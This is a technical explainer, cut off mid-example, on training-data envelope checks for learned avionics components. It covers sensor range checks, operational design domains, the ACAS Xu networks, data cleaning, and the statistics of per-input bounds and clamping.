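# Training-data envelope checks for learned avionics components

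## From sensor range checks to training-data envelopes

A training-data envelope check runs on board an aircraft beside a learned function, usually a neural network trained on examples. It compares each new input with the range of situations the examples covered and raises an alarm when the input lies outside that range. Developers add the check because their evidence that the function works also comes from examples, so it does not extend to situations the examples did not cover. The check is modelled on an older practice in avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, in which flight computers compare sensor signals with fixed limits before using them.

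### Range checks on sensor signals

A range check tests whether a signal *s* lies between two fixed limits, *L* ≤ *s* ≤ *U*. It requires two comparisons and no other signal. Some limits come from the physics of the sensor. For example, angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) can be measured by a vane that turns in the airflow. The vane can rotate only as far as its stops, so a reading beyond them means a broken sensor or a corrupted signal. Other limits come from the aircraft. Today's airliners cannot reach 600 m/s, so an airspeed reading that high is wrong even if it was transmitted without error.

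A system can also use a limit on one signal to determine whether another is usable. The Airbus A330's computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because the vane that measures it needs enough airflow to align itself.

Many systems add a rate-of-change check, which limits how fast the signal may change between samples: |*s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − Δ*t*)| / Δ*t* ≤ *R*. This catches a sudden jump even when the new value is ordinary. On the A330, if the airspeed used by the flight-control computers falls by more than 30 knots within one second, the computers revert to a control mode with fewer automatic protections.

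Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, a survey for NASA, called both checks simple and reliable but limited to "hard" failures, meaning readings that are out of range or wrong by a large amount. They miss "soft" failures, which are small errors or slow drifts that stay within both the range and the rate limit.

When a check trips, the system can switch to other sensors if they measure the same quantity. It can also hold the last good value for a short time. A330 and A340 flight computers used a memorised angle of attack for 1.2 seconds when one source disagreed with the other two, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the ATSB's report on an Australian investigation of an accident in which false readings arrived marked as valid. The system can also block the signal or substitute a default, as Boeing's newer angle-of-attack monitors for the 737 MAX do, according to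 Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*. Finally, it can estimate the missing value from other measurements. Merrill describes a 1974 test in which Wallhagen and Arpasi put rate checks on the rotor-speed and pressure sensors of a turbojet on a ground stand. After four excessive rates in a row, the controller treated the sensor as failed and used an estimate from a stored table. The engine still reached 92 percent of maximum thrust with one sensor lost. With both lost it reached 87 percent, but the engineers had to increase the time allowed for acceleration from 3 seconds to 30.

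Rejecting a signal can also do harm, because the signal may be correct. In 2009, Air France flight 447 had stalled over the Atlantic, with an angle of attack of 41.5°, when its measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots. FlightGlobal reported that the computers then marked the angle of attack invalid and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Over the next 75 seconds, the warning came back eight times as the airspeed fluctuated and the data briefly became valid again. A fixed limit cannot distinguish a false reading from a true one taken in conditions the designers did not plan for.

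### Learned components

A learned component is a function whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of specifying and programming it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, explains that data essentially determine what a machine-learning component does, in the way that instructions determine what a classical algorithm does. The paper covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, which is also where aviation regulators have started.

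Supervised learning goes as follows. The developers collect pairs (*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), each an input with its correct output. They choose a family of functions *h*(*x*; θ) with adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights on its connections. An optimisation routine then searches for the θ that makes the average error small:

minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *u*ᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far an output is from the correct one, and the sum runs over the *n* training pairs. After training, the developers freeze θ and install the function.

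The sum includes only the training points. Where those points are close together, they keep *h* near the true function, as long as the true function does not vary much between neighbouring points. Far from all of them, the sum does not directly constrain *h*. Testing does not usually show how *h* behaves there, because developers tend to draw the test data from the same source as the training data. A low test error is then just more evidence about the region the training data already covers.

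Structural coverage, the standard measure of how thoroughly flight software has been tested, does not help either. It records how much of a program the tests have executed, so in ordinary code an unexecuted branch indicates untested behaviour. In a neural network, however, every neuron takes part in every calculation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test case can therefore give 100 percent coverage.

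Beyond its training data, the function's behavior depends on how its designers built it, not on aerodynamics. A network made of rectified linear units, each of which outputs zero or a straight line, eventually continues in straight lines. One built from units that saturate flattens out to a constant. A radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped bumps, returns to a fixed value once the bumps have died away. In a small demonstration in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem trained a radial basis function network with one input on values between 0 and 1. Outside that interval, its predictions diverge from the true curve and the computed confidence band widens sharply. An installed network normally outputs only the prediction, which may look ordinary.

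Brandl and Battipede (2020) studied a neural network that helps to estimate angle of attack without a vane. They state in *Effects of the Wind Field on the Synthetic Measurement* that nothing can be said about the network's response to inputs beyond the training bounds. An extrapolated output might be good, but the developers have no evidence either way, which is itself a problem in a certified aircraft.

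### A two-input example

A hypothetical learned function takes the airspeed *V* and the angle of attack α and returns the stall margin, the number of degrees left before the wing stalls. It needs the airspeed because the stalling angle falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound.

Its training data cover airspeeds from 60 to 140 m/s. At each airspeed the angle of attack lies between 0.8 and 1.3 times a reference value:

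α_ref(*V*) = 12° × (60/*V*)²

In steady level flight, lift must equal weight. Lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack times the square of the airspeed, so an aircraft that flies faster needs a smaller angle. The factors 0.8 and 1.3 leave room for gentle manoeuvres and changes in weight. All the numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular aircraft.

| Airspeed (m/s) | Smallest α in the data | Largest α in the data |
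|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.6° | 15.6° |
| 100 | 3.5° | 5.6° |
| 140 | 1.8° | 2.9° |

The data form a curved band on a graph of α against *V*, with α higher and more widely spread at low speed than at high speed.

Suppose the sensors report 150 m/s and 2°. A range check on airspeed tests whether the value is physically possible. With limits of, say, 20 and 250 m/s, the reading passes, as it should, because the aircraft may well be flying at that speed. An envelope check tests whether the training data included such a situation. These readings fail because the fastest training example was at 140 m/s.

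After a range alarm the sensor is suspect, and every system that uses its signal should look for another source. An envelope alarm on a sound reading puts only the learned function in doubt. The airspeed of 150 m/s can still go to the pilot's display and the autopilot, while a conventional method, perhaps a cautious formula, computes the stall margin instead. The range check is still needed, even though the envelope check has much tighter limits on airspeed, because the envelope check protects only one function and its alarm alone does not show whether the sensor is broken or the flight condition is unfamiliar.

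### Three regions that are easy to confuse

"Permitted" and "safe" describe different regions of the input space, although "inside the envelope" can suggest both.

The operational design domain is the set of operating conditions under which the component is specified to work. The idea began with automated cars, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for aviation. EASA gives environment, geography and time of day as examples of restrictions the domain may contain. People write these conditions down, ideally before they collect any data.

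The training-data envelope is the part of input space treated as covered by the training data. The data are a finite set of points with no volume, so someone must decide how far coverage extends around and between them. The usual choices are separate bounds for each input, a convex hull around all the points, or a limit on the distance to the nearest points.

The third region is the set of inputs on which the component is correct, or accurate enough for its purpose. It is specific to one trained function, and retraining on the same data can change it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) calls this region the model scope and describes it as purely theoretical, because mapping it would require knowing the correct output for every possible input.

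Dario and colleagues draw the training data, the model scope and the operational design domain as overlapping areas. The data region and the model scope both lie inside the domain, and they overlap without matching. They present this nesting as a choice that reflects safety authorities' advice to collect data that represent a domain specified beforehand. In principle, the data region and the domain can each extend beyond the other.

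This happened when the same team worked on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The public training set had 12,212 synthetic images, but only 7,868 of them, about 64 percent, had aircraft positions and attitudes inside the specified approach cone. The team discarded the rest before training. An envelope drawn around the full set could have accepted approaches that the specification rules out.

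Envelope checks exist to catch the opposite mismatch. If the stall-margin function is specified up to 160 m/s, the reading of 150 m/s and 2° is inside the operational design domain but outside the envelope. The aircraft is allowed to fly there, so a check on the design domain alone would raise no alarm. The function may still be right at that point, which would make an envelope alarm false, or it may be badly wrong.

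A learned component can also be less accurate than it was during design even when its inputs lie inside both the design domain and the envelope. Brandl and Battipede trained an angle-of-attack estimator on simulated flights in still air, then added a steady vertical wind to the simulation. The inputs stayed within the training bounds, but the errors became larger and more spread out once the wind exceeded 2 m/s.

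An envelope check therefore replaces a region that developers cannot compute with one that they can. How good the substitute is depends on the component and the data, so developers have to measure it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants the gap between specification and data closed before the aircraft flies. Bezzecchi and colleagues list "data completeness" among the properties the FAA has described for a trained model, which requires modelling data to cover the whole domain of valid input values. If a developer fully achieved this, every permitted input would be covered, and an envelope alarm would only ever mean that the aircraft had left its design domain. This is a reasonable ambition with two inputs, but it is much harder to achieve, or even to demonstrate, with images or a dozen flight parameters that vary together.

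### The ACAS X collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have built neural networks for ACAS Xu that are a standard test case for learned avionics and are small enough to describe completely.

The system takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. In the original design, the on-board computer looks up the advisory in a very large precomputed table.

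The table's size is a problem. Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing it with neural networks trained to reproduce its contents. This cuts the memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes, according to *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from ANITI, the artificial-intelligence institute in Toulouse. There are 45 networks, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six layers of 50 neurons.

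This case differs from the stall-margin function in two ways. First, the operational design domain is a set of predefined ranges, one for each input, and the table has entries throughout those ranges. The developers can therefore take training examples from anywhere in the domain, so the design domain and the envelope nearly coincide. Second, the table supplies a reference answer everywhere, which makes it possible to examine the third region directly.

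ANITI did so with industry partners. They fixed the two speeds, divided the space of the remaining inputs into 304,000 small boxes, and tried to show for each box that the network could give only advisories that the table also gives there. The most successful of the four methods they compared confirmed 286,023 boxes, or 94 percent. An unconfirmed box may not contain a wrong advisory, since the method may have been too coarse to confirm it. But all these boxes lie within the specified ranges, so an envelope check would not flag them. The institute's proposed architecture handles them with a safety net, a backup for regions where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

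## Choosing the variables and the data that define the envelope

The ACAS Xu networks are an easy case, because the lookup table supplies data for the whole design domain. Developers of most other learned components must first decide which variables the envelope check will monitor, and then which records count as evidence of coverage. Mistakes in either choice carry over into the check, whether it uses separate bounds, a convex hull or distances.

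### Which variables to monitor

The simplest choice is the component's own inputs. *A Data-Driven Approach to Identify Flight Test Data* (Lerro, Brandl and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that helps estimate the angle of attack of an ultralight aircraft. It has seven inputs: the impact pressure (which depends on airspeed), the rate of change of that pressure, two accelerations, the pitch angle, the pitch rate, and a first estimate of the angle of attack from flight mechanics. A check on these inputs needs no extra sensors and tests exactly what the network is about to process. It misses any condition that changes the correct answer but is not an input, such as the vertical wind in Brandl and Battipede's simulations.

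When the input is a picture, the raw pixels are a poor basis for an envelope. Dario and colleagues took their training set from LARD, a public collection of landing images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection's second version, which has about 110,000 pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture is a point in a space of more than 3 million dimensions. Separate bounds on every pixel would exclude almost nothing, because over that many pictures nearly every pixel is dark in some and bright in others. Distances between pictures can also mislead, because a slight turn of the aircraft shifts the whole scene by a few pixels, which changes many values without making the runway any harder to find.

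Defining the envelope in words gives developers nothing to measure. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with such a definition, the set of all images that a camera could see during a landing, and calls it unexploitable.

One alternative is to monitor the flight condition with other sensors. For landing, Cappi and colleagues describe the aircraft's position and attitude with six numbers, whose ranges together form an approach cone:

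| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway axis | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Satellite navigation can supply the aircraft's position, and inertial sensors can supply its attitude. The limits can vary with position. In the revised cone of Bougacha and colleagues, the aircraft may roll by up to 30° when it is more than 4,500 m from the runway threshold, but by only up to 10° in the last 2,500 m.

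Some flight-condition variables take work to obtain. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone whose neural network detects people on a landing site. People look smaller from higher up, so the monitor needs the height above the ground. Satellite navigation gives the height above a reference ellipsoid, so the monitor has to subtract the terrain elevation, which it gets from a stored map. Other variables may have no practical sensor. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, give the example of a road surface, which is easy to specify as cobblestones or concrete but may be hard to classify with a sensor. Developers can then look for a stand-in. The drone team used a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, to keep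 the aircraft over an airfield with a uniform background and away from trees, cars and houses.

Position and attitude do not measure image quality. When Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to their test images, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a check on the approach cone could not detect the degradation.

The other alternative is to compute a few summary properties of each picture. Torens and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts on environment perception:

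- Brightness is the mean grey value divided by 255. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed picture.
- Saturation is the mean colour saturation, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread: *H* = −Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*. Dividing by the maximum of 8 gives a number between 0 and 1. Low contrast produces low entropy.
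- Edge amount is the share of pixels that exceed a value of 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Blur reduces it.

The drone team planned two sets of limits on these properties. Fixed limits reject pictures that are too dark or blurred for any purpose, much as a range check rejects an impossible airspeed. Limits derived from the network's training pictures then reject usable pictures that differ too much from them.

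Summary properties contain almost no information about what the picture shows. Turning a picture upside down changes none of the four, and a street scene can easily have the same values as an airfield. Dario and colleagues therefore use them only for changes in appearance, and note that detecting unfamiliar content requires a method that can interpret the picture. The properties are also only indirectly linked to the specification. If the specification permits mist, someone has to work out which contrast and brightness values mist produces, and Cappi and colleagues want the rationale for that translation documented.

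Checks on flight condition and checks on image properties miss different problems, so a system can run both. The drone's software accepts a detection only if neither check raises an alarm.

### The specified, operated and trained regions

Once developers have chosen the variables, they can compare the region they specified with the region their data cover. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) provide terms for this in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, and intended them for a joint standard of the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE. They sort a domain's parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind and, for cameras, brightness. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude, Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed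 of sound) and pitch angle. System health parameters specify whether the component must still work after, for example, a sensor failure or damage to a control surface.

Developers who consider only the first two groups may collect all their data from a healthy aircraft. The envelope then covers only healthy flight, although the specification may cover more.

Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned function for take-off with two parameters, Mach number and altitude. The specification covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. In service, heavy aircraft such as freighters often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the operated region extends to Mach 0.5. Either the engineers meant to exclude freighters, or they forgot a requirement that is discovered only once freighters use the function. The trained region is smaller than both because there are too few records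 of take-offs below sea level, so the developers confine the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above. A take-off at Mach 0.2 from −500 ft is therefore within the specification but outside the envelope.

Kaakai and colleagues also define six categories of data. They confine the model to the region from 0 to 15,000 ft, and the examples below refer to that region.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
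| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Erroneous data that land in the interior | A flight at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
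| Novelty | Data that look in-domain only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, when the description omits air temperature |

How a point is classified depends on the region being considered. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a legitimate corner case for the "ML constituent", the larger unit that contains the model and its surrounding software. If such a take-off occurs, the constituent must still handle it by some means other than the model.

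Some corner cases are infeasible. For example, Mach 0 and 15,000 ft are each within range, but an aircraft cannot be about to take off at 15,000 ft because no runway exists at that altitude. Kaakai and colleagues therefore draw the domain as an irregular pentagon instead of the rectangle that separate limits on Mach number and altitude would produce.

The inlier in the table comes from a scaling error in data preparation. The novelty arises because the speed of sound rises with temperature, so a given airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a warm day, and the model responds as it would to a different take-off. An envelope check on Mach number and altitude accepts both points.

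The three regions also differ in real projects. Torens and colleagues' drone could operate from the ground up to 100 m, at up to 15 m/s and with the camera tilted by up to 45°. They set the person detector's domain at 20 to 50 m, up to 10 m/s and up to 10° of tilt, based on the available training data and engineering judgement. The detector is therefore outside its domain for the last 20 m of every landing. Either the system must check whether the site is clear before the drone descends below 20 m, or people must be detected some other way during the rest of the descent.

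Even a large set of recorded encounters can leave gaps because, unlike a lookup table, it includes only the situations that happened to arise. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) automatically drew a region around the recorded states from each of two experimental versions of ACAS X, using 622,110 states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance. Even at the most lenient setting they evaluated, the regions contained only 63 and 66 percent of the test points that lay inside the known domains. They had placed half of all test points near recorded states, so the regions probably cover an even smaller share of each domain's volume.

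### Cleaning the data

One bad record can disable part of an envelope check. Suppose the developers use the largest airspeed in the stall-margin data as the upper bound, and a corrupted sample gives an airspeed of 240 m/s. The bound jumps from 140 to 240 m/s, and the envelope check then accepts any airspeed in between. A range check with a limit of 250 m/s would not have removed the record, but a rate-of-change check probably would have if the neighbouring samples were 130 m/s.

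Deleting every point that a statistical test marks as an outlier can remove valid data, because an outlier in this sense is a value far from the bulk of the data and may well be inside the domain. In the flight-test records of Lerro and colleagues, such a test marked 48.9 percent of the points as outliers because the rest were crowded into a small region. They point out that these outliers cover most of the flight envelope. Deleting them would have left a narrow training-data envelope and a check that raised alarms in ordinary manoeuvres.

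Developers should delete a record only when they have evidence of an error, such as an invalid-data flag, a disagreement with a second sensor or a physical impossibility. Bougacha and colleagues did this for LARD. They removed images in which the simulated camera was inside a hillside or below the ground, or in which the runway markings were missing or badly degraded. This left about 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 images they had planned.

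Duplicate records distort the typical spacing between training points, though they do not change the minimum and maximum values or the convex hull. Developers often compare a new point's distance from the data with this spacing to judge whether the point is too far away. If more than half the records have an exact copy, the median spacing is zero, and a limit based on it would reject every input that does not exactly repeat a training point.

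Christensen and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. Their method surrounds each data point with a bell-shaped zone whose width depends on the spacing between neighbours. When they added duplicates to a synthetic dataset, the overlap between the resulting region and the one from the clean data fell to 0.685, where 1 is a perfect match. Merging records within the same small cell raised it to 0.936. The cells should match the resolution of the recording equipment, since wider cells merge different conditions and narrower ones leave some duplicates.

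Near-duplicates are common in flight data because the equipment samples many times a second. Lerro and colleagues set a threshold for each of the seven inputs, including 15 Pa for impact pressure and 1° for pitch angle. They deleted one of any two records that differed by less than the threshold on every input, which reduced the data from 511,103 records to 13,248. If every deleted record is within the thresholds of one that remains, no bound moves by more than the threshold for that input.

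Their main purpose was to correct uneven coverage. The test flights contained very little steady flight, about one point for every 100,000 recorded during manoeuvres (elsewhere in the paper the ratio is 1 to 10,000). As a result, an earlier version of the estimator was off by an average of 1.03° in steady conditions. An envelope check with separate bounds for each variable would not have flagged this weakness, because the pitch rate and the change in pressure are close to zero in steady flight, which is in the middle of the range that manoeuvres cover.

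After pruning, the team added 200 artificial steady points, calculated from a straight line fitted to the few steady stretches in the records. The mean error fell to 0.41°. The largest error fell from 1.37° to 0.69°, which is still above the target of 0.5°. It is debatable whether such points should count towards the envelope. The network trained on them, but their correct outputs come from the fitted line, so the evidence of coverage depends on how accurate that line is.

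Units and scaling also affect distances. In the stall-margin data, airspeed varies by 80 m/s and the angle of attack by 13.8°. If the software stores the angle in radians, a difference of 10° adds only 0.17 to the distance, as much as a difference of 0.17 m/s in airspeed, so a distance check would hardly respond to the angle. The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its range. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling, their region does not depend on the choice of units. Errors in the data must be removed before scaling, because the false reading of 240 m/s would more than double the airspeed range and so shrink every scaled difference in airspeed by more than half. Bounds and convex hulls do not depend on scaling, as long as the aircraft uses the same units as the training data.

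Developers need data held out from training to set the alarm threshold and estimate the false-alarm rate. If they pick individual records at random from the same flights, nearly every held-out record will closely resemble a training record from a fraction of a second earlier. The threshold will then cause more false alarms on new flights than it did in development. Dividing the data by whole flights or locations avoids this problem. Dario and colleagues trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. Bougacha and colleagues split LARD by airport, with about half in each set. Christensen and colleagues also set aside the held-out data before merging duplicates, so that conditions appear in it as often as they do in operation. Otherwise, the estimated false-alarm rate would give rare conditions too much weight.

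### Where the specification and the data disagree

Data can be checked against a specification only for the variables recorded with it. In their audit of LARD's training images, Dario and colleagues tested only the six variables of the approach cone. Their specification also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway, but LARD has no information about weather or lighting. The 64 percent of images they kept had therefore passed only the tests on those six variables. This probably mattered little for these images, which came from Google Earth and could not include bad weather. With real footage, the same audit could let foggy approaches into the training data, and an envelope based on that data would then include fog.

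The edge of the specified domain can also be uncertain. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same runway has slightly different positions in different image sources, so an aircraft position near the edge of the cone may be inside it for one source and outside it for another. They label a band of positions near the boundary as a separate "Extended ODD" so that developers can include or exclude it.

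Data from beyond the specification can be useful for training. A function that has examples on both sides of a limit does not have to extrapolate at the limit, and Kaakai and colleagues accept a model domain larger than the system's as a way to add robustness. But the extra data should not enlarge the region in which the aircraft relies on the component because, as Christensen and colleagues warn, a region drawn from data includes any unsafe conditions in the records. The aircraft should use the component only when the input lies inside both the operational design domain and the envelope. Dario and colleagues arrange their monitors this way, with the domain check first. If the aircraft cannot measure a condition in the specification, the domain check cannot enforce it, and the developers should draw the envelope only from data that satisfy that condition.

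Where the specification extends beyond the data, the envelope should end where the data end. If the stall-margin function is specified up to 160 m/s and the data stop at 140 m/s, raising the bound to 160 m/s would remove the alarms without adding evidence. The developers can collect more data, or restrict the function and let a conventional method handle the rest, as in the take-off example. The better option depends on how often the aircraft enters the gap. Take-offs from below sea level are rare, so a fallback may be enough. The drone enters its gap on every landing, which is a strong reason to collect pictures from below 20 m.

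In the third case, the freighters regularly operate outside both the specification and the data. Repeated alarms between Mach 0.4 and 0.5 would reveal the missing requirement. Kaakai and colleagues recommend analysing such in-service records and, where necessary, revising the domains of both the model and the unit that contains it. The developers would then need training data for the faster take-offs before extending the envelope to Mach 0.5.

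## Setting a lower and an upper bound for each input

The simplest envelope check has a separate minimum and maximum for each input. After cleaning the training data, the developers record the smallest and largest value of every input *j*:

*L*ⱼ = minᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ and *U*ⱼ = maxᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

In flight, the software accepts a new input *x* only if *L*ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *U*ⱼ for every *j*. With *d* inputs, the check requires 2*d* stored limits and at most 2*d* comparisons per sample. For ten inputs in single precision, the limits occupy 80 bytes, and the training data need not be stored on board. The accepted region is a box, which for the stall-margin function is a rectangle from 60 to 140 m/s and from 1.8° to 15.6°.

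Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as 0/0. Whether a bounds check catches NaN depends on how the programmer writes the comparison, because comparing NaN with any value using <, >, ≤ or ≥ gives "false". A program that raises an alarm if *x* < *L* or *x* > *U* therefore lets NaN through, while one that accepts *x* only if *L* ≤ *x* and *x* ≤ *U* rejects it.

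Some file formats store the limits with the network. The .nnet format dates from 2016 and describes collision-avoidance networks in plain text. Each file lists the layer sizes, the input minima, the input maxima, the means and ranges for scaling, and the weights, in that order. The minima and maxima are meant to keep inputs within the training range, but the format does not specify how a program should do that. pycasx, a Python package that can run such networks, loads the limits along with the weights. According to its documentation, its evaluation functions return only the network's output, so a program that needs an out-of-range alarm has to compare the inputs with the limits itself.

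The ACAS Xu networks have the following limits, according to *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018):

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Bearing of the intruder | −π | π |
| Relative heading of the intruder | −π | π |
| Own speed | 100 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |

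An unmanned helicopter that slows to a hover falls below the lower bound on its own speed. The bounds on the two angles cover the full circle, so checking them can detect only a wrong unit or convention, such as a bearing of 90 sent in degrees instead of radians.

A minimum and maximum can fail as bounds for angles that cover only part of the circle. If all the training flights had headings within 10° of north, the records contain values from 0° to 10° and from 350° to 360°. The minimum and maximum are then about 0° and 360°, so the check accepts every heading. Bounds on the sine and cosine of the heading avoid this problem.

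Developers can choose limits other than the extremes of the data. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The network takes 25 successive values of each parameter, and the same pair of limits applies to all 25, so 28 stored numbers cover 350 input values. The limits may be narrower than the sensor ranges, to exclude areas where the data are too sparse or where the network performs badly. Excluding areas of bad performance depends on test results, not on data coverage.

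The helicopter software has a second set of limits, which it uses to scale each parameter to a value between 0 and 1. These follow the sensor ranges, for example 0 to 90 m/s for speed. A developer who reused them for the envelope check would get little more than a sensor range check.

### How often ordinary flights violate the bounds

A new sample can fall outside the bounds even on an ordinary flight, because a finite set of records rarely contains the most extreme values that will ever occur. The probability of this is easy to calculate if the *N* training records and the new sample are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the *N* + 1 samples is equally likely.

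Take one input that varies continuously, so that no two values are equal. Each of the *N* + 1 values has the same chance of being the largest, so the new value is the largest with probability 1/(*N* + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability, and it cannot be both. Therefore:

P(*x*ⱼ < *L*ⱼ or *x*ⱼ > *U*ⱼ) = 2/(*N* + 1)

With *d* inputs, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2*d*/(*N* + 1). The true probability may be lower, because the sum counts a sample that violates several bounds more than once. The limit holds whether or not the inputs are independent. With 10 inputs and 9,999 records, the limit is 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent.

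This figure is an average over all the training sets the developers might have collected, and the result for a particular set may be worse. If the *N* records are independent, the probability that the bounds on one input exclude more than a share *p* of future values is (1 − *p*)^*N* + *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The developers therefore need 473 records to be 95 percent confident that the bounds exclude at most 1 percent.

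Limits set at the smallest and largest training values produce few violations, but each additional record can only widen the box, and a single extreme record may set a limit far from all the others. If the fastest training record is at 140 m/s and the next fastest at 125 m/s, the check accepts 135 m/s on the evidence of one record. Developers can instead place the limits at quantiles, for example so that 0.5 percent of the training values lie below the lower limit and 0.5 percent above the upper one.

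Each pair of limits then excludes 1 percent of ordinary values by design. With *d* independent inputs, the check rejects 1 − 0.99^*d* of all samples, which is 3.9 percent for four inputs and 18 percent for twenty. If the inputs always reached their extremes together, the share would stay at 1 percent. To guarantee that the check rejects at most 1 percent of samples with twenty inputs, however the inputs are related, the developers can let each pair exclude only 0.05 percent. Only one record in 4,000 then lies beyond each limit, so they need tens of thousands of records to place the limits with any precision.

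Torens and colleagues derived quantile limits for their four image properties by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The fit reduces the influence of single extreme images, but the limits then depend on whether the curve has the right shape where there are few images. One rule they suggest is to flag an image if any property is outside its limits. Dario and colleagues tested this rule on runway images.

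All these calculations assume that the records are exchangeable, which is not true of flight records. Successive samples from one flight resemble each other, while the next flight may have a heavier load, different weather or another pilot. Torens and colleagues recorded 6,993 images on only twelve flights. With *N* = 6,993, the formula gives a violation probability of 0.03 percent per input, which is far too low for an image from a new flight.

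Treating whole flights as exchangeable is more realistic. The highest value on a new flight exceeds the highest on all *n* earlier flights with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the same applies to the lowest value falling below all earlier ones. The chance that an input leaves its bounds during the new flight is therefore at most 2/(*n* + 1). With twelve earlier flights, this limit is 15 percent per input. To guarantee that a ten-input check raises an alarm on no more than 1 percent of flights, the developers would need data from 1,999 flights. This guarantee also depends on the aircraft being used in service as it was during data collection. Test pilots who fly deliberately varied manoeuvres may cover a wider range than airline pilots do, in which case alarms will be rarer than calculated here.

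### Clamping and rejecting

When a value is outside its limits, the software can reject the whole input and raise an alarm, or it can clamp the value, which means replacing it with the nearest limit:

clamp(*x*ⱼ) = min(max(*x*ⱼ, *L*ⱼ), *U*ⱼ)

If any parameter is out of bounds, the helicopter estimator's software marks the estimated weight as invalid, and the systems that use that estimate must operate without it.

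Clamping keeps the function available and avoids an abrupt switch to something else. It also keeps each input within its limits, so anything a verifier such as Marabou has proved about the network's outputs over the whole box still holds. Outside aviation, *HydroGEM* (2025) describes a model that checks river-flow records and clamps its training inputs to within three standard deviations of the mean to reduce the influence of measurement spikes and brief sensor failures.

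The danger is that the network then gives an answer that is right for a different situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) uses VCAS, a simplified open-source counterpart of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. VCAS covers vertical rates of up to 100 ft/s (6,000 ft/min) in either direction, while the ACAS X standard has a design maximum of 10,000 ft/min. At run time, the paper's software replaces the measured state with the closest point on a fixed grid, so a vertical rate of 150 ft/s would become 100 ft/s.

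Suppose an aircraft is flying level and an intruder 3,000 ft above it is descending at 150 ft/s. The two will be closest in 20 seconds.

| | Actual encounter | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's rate of descent | 150 ft/s | 100 ft/s |
| Descent in 20 seconds | 3,000 ft | 2,000 ft |
| Height difference at the closest point | 0 ft | 1,000 ft |

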